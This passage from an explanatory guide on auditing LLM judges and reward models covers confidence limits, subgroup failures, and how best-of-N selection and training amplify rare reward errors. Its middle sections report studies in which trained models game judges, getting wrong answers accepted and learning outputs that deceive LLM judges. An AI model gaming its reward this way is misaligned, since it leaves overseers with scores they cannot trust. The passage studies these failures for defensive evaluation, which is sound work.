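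The limit is valid only if the trials are independent. If the 300 requests were five rewordings each of 60 originals, and the classifier always treated rewordings alike, the auditor would effectively have 60 trials and an upper limit of about 5%. Dividing the trials among conditions also raises the limit for each condition. With 30 requests in each of ten languages, the limit for any one language is nearly 10%.

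### Failures that the average conceals

Even a precise estimate of the average effect can hide large effects that cancel. Suppose half of the 400 pairs are essays and half are calculations, and the flips are as follows:

| | Losses | Gains | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays (200) | 24 | 4 | −10 points |
| Calculations (200) | 4 | 24 | +10 points |
| All pairs (400) | 28 | 28 | 0 |

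McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1 on all 400 pairs, but about 0.0002 on each half. Someone who uses the judge only for essays would have a serious problem that the overall test can't detect. The auditor can test such groups separately if they are in the plan and count towards the correction for multiple tests.

A rare failure barely lowers average accuracy. If padding reverses the verdict only for questions about drug doses, and these make up 1% of the population, overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. A random sample of 400 pairs would contain about four such questions. An auditor who suspects the problem would get a much better test by deliberately collecting 50 of them.

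Overall agreement with reference labels can be similarly misleading. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all responses, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. But when GPT-5's scores were used to pick the best response to each prompt, the picks achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would have achieved.

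Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. For some prompts, every model's response was poor and the judge scored them all low, which raised the correlation but didn't help to choose among the responses. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the comparisons were ties. When it compared responses directly, on a matched set of 7,000 pairs, the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. That set included 500 very easy pairs, which inflated both figures.

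### Small average errors and strong selection

Developers often use a judge to select or train other models, and this changes which responses the judge sees. Suppose that one response in 1,000 contains an odd phrase that makes a reward model give it the highest possible score, although it is worthless. An audit of 300 random responses has a 74% chance of missing the phrase entirely. Now suppose a developer generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N:

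| Responses generated (N) | Chance that the developer keeps a worthless one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

The reward model is the same in every row, and its average error on random responses stays tiny. The error becomes common among the selected responses because selection favors high scores, whatever their cause.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this problem in general. They measure how far the quality of the selected response falls short of that of a good alternative policy. Their upper limit for the shortfall has two parts. One shrinks as N grows, because a larger set of responses is more likely to include a good one. The other grows with N:

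√(N × ε²)

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on responses from the original language model. In the example, with scores from 0 to 1, ε² is about 0.001. Leaving out constants, this part is about 0.3 for 100 responses and 1 for 1,000, which is the entire scale.

They also prove that in some cases the shortfall grows at this rate. This is a worst-case result, so a small average error can still lead to bad selected responses, but it doesn't have to. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. A more cautious selection method, which limits how strongly it favours high scores, largely avoided the fall in accuracy.

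Training shifts the responses in a similar way. In the standard theory, a language model trained on a reward r gives each response a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(r / β)

where a smaller β allows the model to move further from its starting point. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use this formula to show that errors among the highest-scoring responses matter most. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 before training and β is 0.1, the top tenth of scores accounts for 63% of the responses after training. An audit based on 400 responses from the untrained model would contain only about 40 from that range.

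Their analysis assumes that the reward depends only on a response's true quality, so two equally good responses always get the same score. A preference for length breaks this assumption. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which the assumption fails. A language model has three possible responses, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward ranks the two common responses correctly but gives the rare, worst one the highest score because of an irrelevant feature. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards that response, which an audit would rarely have sampled.

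### Experiments with models trained against judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems, using a judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and stayed unchanged throughout. Wang fixed the threshold for accepting a solution so that each judge initially accepted 80% of the correct ones. For a language model with half a billion parameters, four of the judges gave these results:

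| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy on new problems, before and at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |

An audit before training would have found almost no difference between the first three judges, yet they ended up accepting 76% to 89% of wrong answers. The audit would still have had some value, because across twelve combinations of model and judge, the judge was generally harder to exploit when it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

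The wrong answers that the judges accepted were often fluent. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The solution gets every step right except the final sum, which it gives as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest Qwen2.5 judge accepts it.

Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four percentage points in any of the twelve combinations. Wang also trained both models by rewarding them for correct answers. The larger one, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one's gain of 2.2 points could be due to chance. The smaller model may therefore have failed to improve with the judges because the training was short, not because of the judges themselves. The study also used only very small models and one kind of task, and omitting the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model probably made the judges easier to exploit.

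The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same general pattern across several training methods and model sizes. Scores keep rising after true quality has stopped improving, and quality eventually falls. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained on it. Audited risk predicted training results better in Zang and colleagues' experiment, though under favourable conditions.

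A better judge can also be exploited in ways that are harder to notice. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained language models against judges that reason before they decide. The trained models earned high marks from a separate, stronger judge by learning to write outputs that deceive language-model judges in general. These outputs also scored well on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

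If a judge is used in training, the auditor should repeat the audit on responses from the model being trained, with new human labels or checkable answers. Auditors can also search deliberately for responses that a reward model misjudges, instead of waiting for them to appear during training. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) report in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* that such a search finds failures that preset perturbations miss. A search can prove that a failure exists, but it doesn't measure how common the failure is in ordinary use.

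### Why the judge responds to the condition

If the comparison is sound, the invented audit shows that padding changes the judge's verdicts, but several mechanisms could produce the same 44 losses and 20 gains. The judge may treat length itself as a sign of quality, respond to a more confident tone in the padded text, or overlook an error that the padding has moved further from the start. The cause may also lie outside the model. The judges in Wang's experiments received only the first 1,500 characters of a solution, and with a limit like that, padding could push a mistake past the cutoff.

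The distinction matters for the remedy, because retraining a judge to ignore length would not fix a character limit. Further paired tests can narrow the possibilities, for example by placing the error at the start of the padded answer or by adding padding in a hesitant tone. But these tests only compare inputs with verdicts. To show which internal computation is responsible, researchers would have to examine the model's internal activity, change the suspected part and check whether the effect of padding disappears.

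A judge's written reasons are not enough to show why it reached a verdict, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached that verdict. Li and colleagues had good evidence that a higher temperature makes verdicts less consistent. After reading some of the judges' responses, they hypothesized that higher temperatures lead to a more thorough but less decisive analysis, but their measurements of consistency would fit other explanations equally well.

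### Three ways to word the result of the 400 pairs

An auditor would be overclaiming to write, "We are 99.7% certain that the judge is biased towards long answers, so developers should not use it." The percentage is a misreading of the p-value. The audit tested only padding added to the worse answer, so it does not show that the judge favours long answers in general or that length itself caused the losses. It also covered only one version of the judge and one kind of question. The recommendation is premature because the loss may be below the three-point margin and the alternatives may be worse.

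If the 400 pairs are a random sample of the stated population, a p-value of 0.003 from a single comparison planned in advance is good evidence of some loss of accuracy across that population. An auditor who writes "The judge got 24 fewer verdicts right on these 400 pairs, but no conclusion about other pairs is possible" would then be claiming too little, because the purpose of the test was to support a conclusion about untested pairs.

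A justified version, assuming that the auditor did sample the pairs at random and that people checked the padded answers, would be:

"We tested one dated version of the judge, with the prompt and settings used in practice, on 400 randomly sampled pairs of answers. Padding the worse answer to about twice its length lowered accuracy from 80% to 74%, a loss of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 10; McNemar's test, p = 0.003). This is good evidence that such padding makes the judge less accurate on questions of this kind. We have only weak evidence that the loss exceeds our margin of three points (one-sided p = 0.065). We have not repeated the test on new pairs, tested other kinds of padding or examined responses from a model trained against this judge."
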